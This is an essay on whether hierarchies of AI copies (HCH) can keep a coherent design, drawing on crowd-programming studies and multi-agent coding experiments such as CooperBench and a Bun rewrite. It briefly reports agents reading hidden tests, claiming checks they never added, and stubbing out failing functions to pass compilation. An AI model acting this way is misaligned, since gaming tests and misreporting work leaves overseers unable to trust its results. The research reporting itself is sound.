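Most of the changes came from the middle of the hierarchy. The figures for the three projects imply that team leads proposed 68%, the leaders at the top 22% and other workers 9%, although the paper's text swaps the last two figures. This suggests that a leader need not notice every flaw in a plan if people further down can propose corrections. The rounds of revision that Ought described would give copies in HCH more of the freedom these workers had.

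The card game provides a small test of conceptual integrity. The leaders hired 12 poets to write a short verse for each card. They then decided that the poems needed a consistent tone, so they put one person in charge of the whole set, hiring another poet to review the poems and integrate them.

A node with a bounded context could perhaps have read the poems for all 160 cards. One of them has 15 words. If that length is typical, together they come to about 2,400 words, fewer than the 3,000 that the root could read in the earlier calendar example. Rewriting them would take much longer than reading them, but the root could at least have noticed that the tone was inconsistent. It could not have read 52,000 lines of code to check for similar inconsistencies.

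The Accenture project came close to testing Brooks's law. User comments had already delayed it when the leader decided he had too few developers and hired six more. He later feared missing the deadline and going over budget, and the teams cut back the plan. The new developers may have slowed the project, or the plan may have needed cutting anyway, since one developer also had a family emergency. As McConnell would point out, nobody knows when the project would have finished without the new developers.

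*No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein, 2018) examines how fixed workflows limit complex work. 1Cademy's notes on the subject, *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting* (2021), give two reasons such workflows fail. Workers who find a better solution may be unable to use it, and people who can finish their own step alone tend to think about that step instead of the final product. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023), which reviews 107 papers, also suggests using adaptable structures for language models when the aim is creative work.

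A copy in HCH that receives one piece of a question is in a similar position to a worker who is given one step of a workflow. However, HCH's workflow is not fixed in quite this way, because every node chooses how to divide its own question.

### Small projects with a designer in charge

Whenever a crowd in one of these projects produced a working application, someone outside the small tasks could see the whole. That fits Brooks's claim about design, but none of the researchers tested it by removing the designer. The relay had no designer and did badly, but it also differed from the other projects in its problems, its software and the way its players took turns. A fairer test would give the same problems to relays with one player who returns every fifth turn and to relays without such a player.

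The designers also had far more time than a node. At NTT, the two engineers each spent a week on design before the crowd wrote any code, and the leaders of the flash organizations had six weeks. Those leaders also often rehired workers who already knew the project. A typical task there took about three hours, and when only small bugs remained, workers stopped updating the official plan and resolved the bugs together as they arose. These projects are therefore evidence for adaptable hierarchies of people who can talk to one another, but only weak evidence about HCH.

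All the projects were small. At 2,000 working hours a year, the three flash organizations together used about 1.6 person-years, while OS/360 took about 5,000. One person can plausibly understand most of an application for ambulance crews, so a leader's success in directing its design is weak evidence about a system thousands of times larger. Valentine and colleagues thought their method might not suit work that depends on years of familiarity with a codebase like Google's. They also had no comparison group, because they wanted to show only that such organizations could succeed.

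The projects lasted seven weeks at most, which is too short to show what happens when people have to keep changing a program. Naur's compiler took about ten years to lose its structure. Aghayi and colleagues expected new requirements to force changes to the functions and data that the client had specified, and to any code that relied on them. They suggested that a senior member of the crowd might help keep the design consistent. They also suggested letting the crowd create the initial design by filling in tables of design decisions and the alternatives for each. The crowd in their to-do experiment did not try this, so the experiment does not show whether people working in 15-minute pieces can choose the functions as well as write them.

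## Experiments with AI coding agents working as peers

AI coding agents are language models that can read, edit and run code. They resemble the copies in HCH more closely than crowd workers do, because a team can consist entirely of copies of one model, each able to read only a limited amount at once. Researchers can also give the same task to the same kind of team many times, which helps them distinguish bad luck from a bad way of dividing the work.

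### Two features and one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two agents could add two features to the same program at the same time. The researchers wrote 199 features, each with its own tests, for 12 open-source libraries. Pairing features for the same version of a library gave 652 tasks. The researchers also wrote joint solutions containing all the features in each group, to make sure that the features were compatible. But the features overlapped in the code, and in 77% of the tasks the researchers' separate solutions for the two features conflicted.

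Each agent saw only its own feature's description and worked on its own copy of the code. It could send messages to its partner but could not look at its partner's changes. When both had finished, the researchers merged the two sets of changes, using a small model to clear up trivial conflicts, and ran both sets of tests. A pair succeeded only if the merged program passed everything. For comparison, the researchers gave both features to one agent:

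| Model | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6% | 5% |

GPT-5 completed 315 tasks alone and 183 as a pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 307 alone and 168 as a pair. Each agent could take up to 100 actions, and raising that limit did not improve the results, so the pairs did not fail because they ran out of actions. Both agents in a pair ran the same model, so they presumably had much the same habits and tastes, as the copies in HCH would, but this did not keep their code compatible.

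On 46 tasks from three groups of features, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Each additional agent presumably brought an additional feature, so there was more to get right. If every feature had the same independent chance of working, 68.6% for two would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four. The actual results were lower, which suggests that the agents also interfered with one another. With so few tasks, though, each percentage could easily be off by ten points, and Khatua and colleagues did not name the model they used for this experiment.

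Stronger models may cope better with larger teams. *CoCoBench* (2026) tests embodied agents, such as robots, on planning rather than coding. The models' average success rate fell only from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed fairly stable.

### Where to edit and what to build

The agents in CooperBench spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. The messages reduced merge conflicts for most models but did not make any model significantly more likely to succeed. With GPT-5 agents, an ordinary merge produced a working program in 20% of tasks when the agents could exchange messages and in 14% when they could not. After the researchers applied two automatic methods for resolving conflicts, both figures rose to 28%.

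Messages were most useful when they were early and specific. Pairs had conflicts 29% of the time if an agent sent a plan in the first turn, and 52% of the time otherwise. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned more line numbers and file names.

Khatua and colleagues explain the results by distinguishing agreement about where to edit from agreement about what to build. In one of their examples, two agents worked on a filter in Jinja, a library that fills templates with data. The filter groups items, such as users by city. One agent had to add an option to treat "CA" and "ca" as different, and the other an option to reverse the order of the groups. They exchanged ten messages, totaling more than 3,000 words, almost entirely about which lines each would edit.

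The option for capital letters was supposed to be off by default, to match Jinja's existing sort filter. The first agent said so, but the second agent, which had added both options to its own version to avoid a conflict, reported that the capital-letters option was on. Neither agent noticed the contradiction, and the pair failed.

Brooks worried about small decisions like this one. A user who knows how the sorting filter treats capitals will expect the grouping filter to treat them the same way. The agents had all the information they needed to make the two filters consistent, and plenty of space to discuss it.

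Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failures to find the causes. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but its partner carried on as if it had said nothing. In 32%, an agent broke a promise, for example by saying it had added a check that was missing from the merged code. In the remaining 26%, communication broke down, often because nobody answered a direct question.

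Better habits could probably fix unanswered questions. It is harder to help an agent that reads an accurate message but doesn't see what it means for its own code. Naur's group B had the same trouble when it overlooked facilities described in the compiler's documentation. The broken promises result partly from the experiment's design, because an agent that could not see its partner's code could not check its partner's claims.

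### Letting agents see each other's code

CooperBench's later *team harness ablation report* compares several arrangements of GPT-5.5 agents on the same 50 tasks. Pairs that could only send messages completed 13, while pairs that could see each other's changes through a shared Git repository completed 28. One agent working alone completed 24.

So a large part of the original loss came from isolation. Messages differ from shared code much as summaries differ from pointers in HCH. A message contains only what the sender thought worth mentioning, whereas an agent with access to the code can look up whatever it turns out to need.

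However, shared code did not give pairs a reliable advantage over one agent. On the full set of tasks, CooperBench (2026) reports success rates of 51% for GPT-5.5 pairs with a shared repository and 56% for a single agent. In about a third of the tasks, both agents ended up with identical code. CooperBench describes this as a failure in which the agents copy from each other until only one of the two features is left. The pairs also saved little time, with a median of 3 minutes 26 seconds against 3 minutes 50 seconds for single agents, which ran on busier machines.

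The comparison also depends on the software that lets the model use its tools. In CooperBench (2026), a later report on the same 50 tasks, pairs did slightly better than a single agent when both used one such program. With another program, pairs did clearly worse, completing 20 of 48 tasks while the single agent completed 28 of 50. The developers treat differences of up to about seven percentage points as noise. On this evidence, two GPT-5.5 peers that share code do about as well as one agent, or slightly worse.

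Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Relic* that Claude Opus 4.6 still did much worse in pairs, completing 13 of 47 tasks compared with 26 for a single agent. They also judged 183 of the benchmark's 652 tasks faulty, usually because the tests required something the description had not mentioned, such as a third file format when the description asked for two. After they removed the faulty tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 66% of the rest alone and 59% in pairs, so the faults do not explain why pairs did worse than single agents. The researchers were not neutral judges of the tasks, because removing the faulty ones also made their own system look better relative to its rivals.

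Teams have sometimes beaten a single agent. Du and colleagues gave larger programming jobs to GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On average, teams of eight fully satisfied 16% of the requirements, compared with 8% for a single agent. The teams used about 13 times as many tokens. That would be poor value for a company, but an HCH tree has unlimited labour. It is unclear how well a single agent would have done with the same number of tokens as a team.

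A strong model may gain less from teammates because it can do more alone. In *TeamBench* (2026), where agents have separate roles rather than working as equal peers, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 35.6% of tasks alone and 37.8% as a team. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did worse alone, gained 20 percentage points.

### How messages grow with the team

In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) recorded who messaged whom, and which files each agent read and wrote, in 1,902 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents. Most teams had one to eight members, and some had sixteen.

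The experiments used two types of task. In the distributed task, the team had to piece together the specification of one function from four parts dealt out among the agents. In the chained task, each agent programmed one or more consecutive steps of a calculation. An agent knew what its own steps should do, but not what the other steps contained or how many there were, so neighbouring agents had to agree on what to pass between their steps.

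On the distributed task, teams of two agents sent an average of 6 messages, teams of four sent 29 and teams of eight sent 71. Messages rose about twelvefold from two agents to eight, while the number of pairs rose 28-fold. Each agent sent about three messages to its partner in a team of two, but only 1.3 on average to each colleague in a team of eight. Much of the growth in messages came from a single round of first contacts, usually early in the run.

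The specification had only four parts, so the teams of eight had more members than the task needed. The four agents without a part sent 62% of the messages, because they had to ask the others for everything. The newcomers Brooks described took up their colleagues' time for much the same reason.

In a chained task with 16 steps, the number of messages per run levelled off as teams grew. Teams of four agents sent 21, while teams of eight and teams of sixteen each sent 47. The teams of sixteen mostly wrote to everyone at once. Messages to individual agents fell from 35 in teams of eight to 12 in teams of sixteen, while broadcasts rose from 12 to 34.

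The amount of reading probably did not level off, though, because a broadcast to a team of sixteen has 15 readers. If every agent read everything addressed to it, each had about 15 messages to read in a team of eight and about 33 in a team of sixteen. For a worker with a bounded context, the amount it has to read matters more than the number of messages the team sends.

Destefanis and Aste also required some teams to coordinate through shared files. On the distributed task, this cut the tokens the agents wrote by about 25% in teams of four and 42% in teams of eight, because an agent could write something once for everyone instead of repeating it to each teammate. On the chained task, the requirement increased the tokens by 17% and 10% respectively, because those agents were already passing their work along in files and now had more to write. A shared document therefore seems most useful when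 everyone needs the same information, such as the main concepts of a design.

These figures are less stable than they look. Destefanis and Aste ran many of the teams that had no coordinator in two batches, using the same model and instructions. The batches agreed closely on the chained task, but on the distributed task one arrangement averaged 31 messages per run in one batch and 2 in the other.

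### A coordinator in name

In some teams, Destefanis and Aste told one agent that it was the coordinator without telling the others. They expected a coordinator to help most when two agents had contradictory instructions, for example about whether an order for zero items was valid.

Having a coordinator brought no reliable gain. In teams of four with contradictory instructions, 8 of 10 runs succeeded with a coordinator and 12 of 20 without one, a difference that could easily be chance. Teams of eight did at least as well without a coordinator. Some agents had searched for the hidden tests and read them, so Destefanis and Aste repeated the key comparisons in a sealed setting, where 69 of 93 runs succeeded with a coordinator and 69 of 91 without one. The effect of shared files on messages also appeared again in the sealed setting.

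Nor did the coordinators become centres of communication. The agents' messages were no more concentrated on one member than in teams without a coordinator.

This is a poor test of Brooks's architect, because the coordinators lacked the architect's recognised authority and thorough knowledge of the system. The tests also accepted only one of the two contradictory instructions, so a coordinator could settle the dispute decisively and still fail by picking the wrong one. The result does show that telling one agent it is the leader is not enough to make it one. For HCH, this means that putting a node at the top of the tree does not by itself make it an architect.

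CooperBench made one GPT-5.5 agent in each pair the leader, responsible for combining its partner's code with its own and testing the result. With a shared task list and a shared folder for exchanging code, these pairs completed 31 of the 50 tasks, compared with 24 for a single agent. Pairs with a leader but no shared folder completed only 15, about as few as peers who could only send messages. Having a leader apparently helped little without good access to the partner's work.

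### The rounding rule that nobody owned

The most revealing failure in Destefanis and Aste's experiments came from a task that calculated invoices in eight chained steps. Teams of two and four agents succeeded in nine runs out of ten. Teams of eight, with one step per agent, failed all ten.

Every failure occurred between the last two steps. Step seven calculated the tax, and step eight produced the finished invoice. The agents had to know whether to round the figures at each step or only at the end. Suppose a price comes to $10.004 and the tax on it to $1.004. Rounding both before adding them gives $11.00, while adding them first and then rounding gives $11.01. The tests required an exact match, so a one-cent difference caused a failure.

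The specification did answer the question, but it split the answer between the two steps. The instructions for step seven were to pass on the tax unrounded, and those for step eight were to round every figure once, at the end. In teams of two and four, one agent owned both steps and could see how the instructions fitted together. In teams of eight, different agents owned the steps, and nobody was responsible for the whole rule. All ten teams of eight discussed rounding, and they exchanged more messages than the teams of four, but none of them settled it.

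Someone who read only the instructions for two neighbouring steps together could have prevented this, so it did not require an architect who knew the whole program. Even a strict reading limit would probably allow that much reading. In an HCH tree, the node that divided the calculation could have stated the rounding rule in both questions. If it did not know that rounding would matter, it could still have asked other copies to compare each step with the next, which takes only seven comparisons for eight steps.

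Dividing the work finely did not always cause failure. In the chained task with 16 steps, all 20 sixteen-agent teams that could choose how to coordinate succeeded, although each agent again had only one step. Teams probably failed at the invoice calculation because it had a rule that applied across a boundary between two agents.

The rounding failure comes from one program, one model and ten runs with eight agents. Destefanis and Aste ran only the distributed task in the sealed setting, so they did not repeat the rounding task there. But access to the hidden answers could only have made the rounding task easier, so it hardly explains why every team failed.

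### Rules for agents who were not there

If agents overlook agreements, software could remind them or stop them from breaking the rules. Du and colleagues built Relic, a system in which agents propose rules after running into trouble. Once the team approves a rule, software tracks who is responsible for following it and can block work that does not comply. In one case, repeated failures led the agents to adopt a rule requiring interface changes to have a review against the written specification and up-to-date test results.

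With this system, two Claude Opus 4.6 peers completed 28 of the 47 CooperBench tasks, compared with 13 for ordinary peers. One agent working alone completed 26, so the rules brought pairs back up to about the level of a single agent but did not clearly make them better.

Du and colleagues then gave rules from earlier projects to new teams of GPT-5.6 Terra agents, which had no memory of those projects and were working on different programs. Teams passed 25% of the tests without the rules, 35% when they received the rules as text, and 41% when the software also enforced them. The advantage of enforcement over text is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 15.6 percentage points.

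These new agents were much like a fresh copy in HCH that receives a design document. The text helped them even though they had not been there when the earlier teams learned its lessons, which is encouraging for a root that must rely on written conventions. In HCH, checking every piece against every convention could replace the enforcement.

But these rules did not contain a design. In the runs with GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.6, 87% of the rules that came into lasting use were about reviewing and merging code, preparing releases, or providing evidence that something worked. A calendar team could follow such rules and review every change to its interfaces without ever deciding whether a weekly meeting is one entry or many.

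### Small tasks and passing tests

The agents in these experiments had little to design. An average feature in CooperBench required changes to 52 lines of code, and the researchers had already decided what each feature should do. The distributed task in Destefanis and Aste's study produced a single function. Even the best results are therefore weak evidence about whether peers could choose the concepts of a large system, which is the job Brooks wanted to give an architect.

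The scores also depended on tests, which can miss incoherence. The contradiction over capital letters in Jinja counted as a failure because the intended default was part of the task. If two agents had each invented an option, with confusingly different defaults, both options could have worked and passed their own tests. Conversely, a program with one clear set of ideas would fail an exact test because of a one-cent rounding error.

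In most of the teams, there was also no agent that had planned the whole job before it was divided. The agents in CooperBench started with separate features, and those in Destefanis and Aste's experiments started with separate parts of a specification. A root node in HCH starts with the whole question and decides how to split it, so systems in which one agent plans the work are a closer comparison.

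## AI systems in which one root agent plans the work

In many AI systems, a root agent divides a job, gives the parts to other agents and combines what they return. The root agent controls the plan, whereas the coordinators in the previous section did so only in name. Some of these systems have been tried only on small benchmark tasks, while others have produced million-line programs.

### Where a coordinator helps

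Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with small teams on six kinds of task. In their centralised teams, a coordinator divided the task among agents that could not talk to one another, then combined their findings. In their decentralised teams, the agents debated as equals. The tools and instructions stayed the same, and the researchers averaged the results over eight or nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic:

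| Task | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Team of peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

On the sixth kind of task, which involved typing commands to manage a computer, a coordinator cut success from 34.4% to 27.8%.

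The financial tasks were easy to divide. One agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, without needing each other's findings. The Minecraft tasks involved almost no work that could be shared. To make a diorite wall, an agent looks up the recipe, places six blocks and crafts the wall. Coordinators still gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, although every agent could already see the inventory. Kim and colleagues rated the two kinds of task as almost equally complex, and concluded that the important difference is whether each step depends on earlier ones.

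The differences on software repairs are too small to mean much. Each model attempted only 20 repairs in each arrangement, so the drop from 52.2% to 50.6% is two or three extra failures in 160 attempts.

Each team also had about the same total number of steps as a single agent, split among its members. HCH does not limit the total, so some of the losses in Minecraft might disappear if every team member had as many steps as the single agent. But more steps would not make it useful for one agent to look up a recipe for another.

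Kim and colleagues argue that coordinators also stop errors from spreading. By one of their measures, errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose members never communicated, 7.8-fold among peers and 4.4-fold under a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the number of wrong answers. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents, and the error measure did not significantly predict success once the researchers controlled for other measures of coordination.

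### Eight agents and a surgical team

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested a much wider range of team sizes. They had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, such as a shop and a library management system. The number of tokens used per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose.

Tokens per agent is a weak measure of productivity because it ignores what the team produces, so it doesn't show that eight is the best size for a team. Adding an agent lowers the average whenever the new agent uses fewer tokens than the others did on average, so an agent that does almost nothing improves the score. Suppose teams of four, eight and sixteen write the same program, using 40,000, 64,000 and 160,000 tokens. Tokens per agent are then 10,000, 8,000 and 10,000. The team of eight scores best, although the team of four did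 the same job with 24,000 fewer tokens.

In the experiment, total token use kept rising as teams grew. A single agent used the fewest tokens, so a larger team was worthwhile only if it wrote better programs or finished sooner, and Wu and colleagues did not report either by team size. Beyond eight agents, each added agent increased the total by more than the existing average per agent, which fits Brooks's account of communication overhead but does not prove it. The experiment also did not test Brooks's law, because all the agents started together.

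Wu and colleagues built a system inspired by Brooks's surgical team. A coordinator splits the work among specialists in areas such as architecture, coding and testing, passes results between them and assembles the program. Unlike Brooks's surgeon, the coordinator can hand even the architecture to a specialist, which makes it more like the root of an HCH tree.

On five web applications, the system completed 85.7% of the required functions, compared with 82.0% for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It used about 2% more tokens and took an average of 215 seconds, compared with 160 for Claude Code. Most of the extra time came from one inventory application. On the other four, the system averaged 152 seconds and Claude Code averaged 143. The token counts for the inventory application look like a misprint, since 1,174 tokens could hardly have produced the 861 lines of working code from one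 system or the 1,070 from the other. Without that application, the two systems still used about the same number of tokens.

The system completed 84% of the functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, another framework of specialised agents, but it used four times as many tokens and took nearly six times as long. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the coordinator, because neither tested the same specialists without one. The applications were also small enough for one agent to handle, as Claude Code's results show.

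### A root that never reads the whole input

A root with a bounded context needs a way to direct work on text it cannot read, and HCH uses pointers for this. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, built a working system with a similar mechanism. It stores the user's input outside the model as a named variable in a programming environment, and the variable's name acts as a pointer. The root model can write code that searches the input, cuts it into pieces and calls another model on any piece.

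Suppose the input is a list of 5,000 questions, preceded by an instruction to count those about a place. The root first receives only the length of the input, its opening lines and instructions for reaching the rest. It writes code to print a few of the questions and check how they are laid out. Next it writes a loop that cuts the list into 50 batches of 100, has another model label every question in each batch, and saves the labels in a second variable. The system shows the root only the beginning of anything the code prints, so the labels cannot fill its context. The root then writes code that counts the labels for places and stores the total in a variable called Final. The system returns that total as the answer, although the root has read perhaps ten of the questions.

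If the root's context holds K tokens and each round adds c tokens, the root can run at most K/c rounds. GPT-5's context holds 272,000 tokens, so as the root it could run at most 136 rounds at 2,000 tokens each. But each round can start any number of calls, so a root that reads very little can still direct a great deal of work.

In the main experiments, GPT-5 was the root and the smaller GPT-5-mini answered its calls, usually without being able to make calls of its own, so the system is not quite a tree of copies. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) examines a stricter arrangement, closer to weak HCH, in which each call receives only the text for its own subproblem and returns only an answer to the call above.

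Zhang and colleagues compared several versions of their system with GPT-5 reading the input directly:

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Input outside, no calls | One level of calls | Up to three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a body of code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| Questions about 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Labelling and counting entries | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
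| Combining information from pairs of entries | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On the first two tasks, nearly all of the gain came from keeping the input outside the root. The 1,000 documents contained 6 to 11 million tokens, far more than GPT-5 could read at once, but each answer depended on only a few of them. Calls to other models helped much more when nearly every entry or pair of entries affected the answer. The last two tasks had only 50 and 20 questions, so small differences in those rows mean little.

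More levels did not always help. With the open model Qwen3-Coder as the root, going from one level to two cut the score for labelling and counting from 48 to 26. Qwen3-Coder often made errors in its code, and additional levels spread these errors.

The task with pairs is the closest of the four to comparing parts of a design, because the root has to relate pieces it hasn't read. But the root learns from the question what kind of relation to look for, while the root of a calendar project would have to work that out itself.

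Another of their experiments tested more directly whether a root can work out how to divide a problem. GPT-5.2 was given long problems made of subproblems that depend on one another. It solved 38.7% of them on its own and 50.6% as the root of a recursive system, but its score fell from 26.0% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% in computer science. When Zhang and colleagues gave it hints about how to break the problems down, its scores in those subjects rose to 32.0% and 46.0%, and its overall score rose to 65.6%.

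The root was therefore much better at managing a good division of the work in these subjects than at finding one. Zhang and colleagues also varied the examples in the root's instructions on the labelling task and found that its first attempt at a split affected the final score, although the root often recovered from a bad one. Brooks's architect has to find the split without hints, and for a new program nobody may yet know which hints would be right.

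### A browser built by planners and workers

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, gave agents a much larger job: building a web browser. Plushcap's *Towards self-driving codebases*, a summary of one of Cursor's posts, says the task overwhelmed a single agent. Plushcap's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a summary of another post, says that when Cursor let agents coordinate themselves through shared files, they ran into bottlenecks and became risk-averse.

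The solution in Cursor's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) was a hierarchy. Planners explore the code and create tasks, and they can start sub-planners for particular areas. Each worker carries out a task without coordinating with other workers or considering the whole project. At the end of each cycle, a judge decides whether to continue. The final design has a root planner, so it looks very much like an HCH tree. But its planners can keep reading the code as it develops, whereas the root of weak HCH only receives answers.

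The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, quotes Cursor's report that hundreds of agents running at once wrote over a million lines of code and used trillions of tokens. Lin, the engineer who ran the experiments, reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that a later version of the system coordinated thousands of agents for a week and made most of the changes to the web browser being built. He did not intend the browser for outside users and expected its code to have imperfections. Willison found that it showed Google's home page mostly correctly, but with a garbled tab name and a huge plus icon near the search button (post reproduced in Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, 2026).

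Web standards had already settled most of what the browser should do. Public test suites, which Willison had called "the cheat code" for such a project, also check whether a browser follows those standards. The internal structure was less settled, and it is hard to tell how much of it came from the planners. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.2 planned better than a model trained specifically for coding, but that Cursor thought the agents' instructions mattered more than the choice of model.

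In another article on Cursor's agents, The Decoder reports that planners with information about one another blocked each other with competing edits. Cursor had agents record their decisions in shared design documents and link to a decision from any code that depended on it. The compiler checked these links, so it could presumably detect a link to a missing document, but not code that didn't follow the decision recorded there.

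### A C compiler and its tests

Success is fairly easy to define for a compiler, because people can use it to build existing programs and see whether they work. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a C compiler from scratch. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000. The compiler was 100,000 lines long and could build Linux for three types of processor.

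Carlini's agents worked in parallel on shared code, so this is not a clear example of a root agent planning the work. They still depended heavily on Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, who had to build the tests, working environment and feedback that let them continue without him, according to a link post also titled *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026). Another set of notes, *Building a C Compiler with a Team of Parallel Claudes*, adds that the method works only when the tests are nearly perfect. Even then, he tried and failed to fix some flaws, including the lack of a 16-bit compiler for x86 processors.

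Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, summarises Lattner as concluding that AI coding automates implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important.

### Moving Bun to another language

Bun is a large set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains how agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. Up to 64 agents worked at a time, and after 11 days the Rust version passed all of Bun's tests. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. The project would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

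Sumner was effectively the architect. He had written the first version of Bun himself and worked on it for five years. He decided that the Rust version should keep the same architecture and look like a direct translation. Before any agent translated a file, he spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should appear in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Other agents recorded how long each piece of data should stay in memory, and Sumner read the results. He then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

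Two other agents reviewed each agent's work. They saw only the changes, without the reasoning behind them, and were told to assume the code was wrong. This narrow view was useful because a reviewer who had followed the author's reasoning might have accepted it too easily. One reviewer noticed that a piece of code would free the same memory twice.

Many things still went wrong. Within the first two minutes of the full run, agents were disrupting one another's unfinished work with commands that affected the whole repository, so Sumner had Claude ban those commands. When he asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins, so he changed the reviewers' instructions. For most of the 11 days, he watched for problems like these and had Claude adjust the process.

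Bun's tests made this possible. They contain over a million checks, and because they are written in TypeScript, the same tests could run against both versions. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any. Even so, the rewrite introduced 19 known bugs, which the team later fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In another case, an agent used a temporary number and noted that a later phase would supply the real one. The temporary number stayed, and it cut the maximum number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded.

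Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model, so he had an interest in the project looking good. One of his claims, that Claude Code had been using the Rust version since June, has some outside support, because Willison (2026) found an unreleased version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code.

### Inherited designs and new ones

Translating a program is much easier to divide among agents than designing a new one, because the agents can look up the decisions they need to share. Suppose agents are translating a calendar program that stores each weekly meeting as a single entry. The agent translating reminders and the one translating invitations can both see this in the old code, so they will agree without exchanging a message, and the root does not have to know that the question exists. Even if the program had thousands of interfaces, the root would not have to read any more.

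Brooks's definition of architecture covers everything users see, and by that definition Bun's architecture was finished before the translation began. The agents only implemented it. Their success supports his view that a large group can build a system once somebody has decided what it should be.

The compiler and the browser inherited less of their design. The C language determines what a compiler must accept, and web standards determine how a browser should treat a page, but neither determines how to arrange the code inside. The agents evidently found arrangements that worked. However, programmers have written about the structure of compilers and browsers for decades, and the models had presumably learned a lot of this in training. They would have less to copy if they were designing a new kind of program.

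Sumner did depart from Bun's old structure in one respect. The Zig code compiled as a single unit, and he wanted to split the Rust code into about 100 units to make it compile faster. These units could not depend on one another in a circle, but many pieces of the old code did. Sumner called these circular dependencies the trickiest class of error. Agents worked out where each affected piece should go, recorded the answers and then moved the code. The move exposed about 16,000 further errors, which the agents divided among themselves and fixed.

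This is modest evidence that agents can redraw the boundaries inside a large program. But they had a lot of help, because the compiler reported errors and the old program showed how the new one should behave. A compiler won't report that two commands take the date in a different order, or that a program has a function most users don't need.

Before anyone can write tests for a new design, someone also has to decide how it should behave, such as what should happen to a reminder when a user cancels one week's meeting. The root of an HCH tree could ask thousands of copies to write tests for a new calendar, but copies with different ideas of a weekly meeting would write tests that no single program could pass. The failures would reveal the disagreement, but someone would still have to choose which idea to use.
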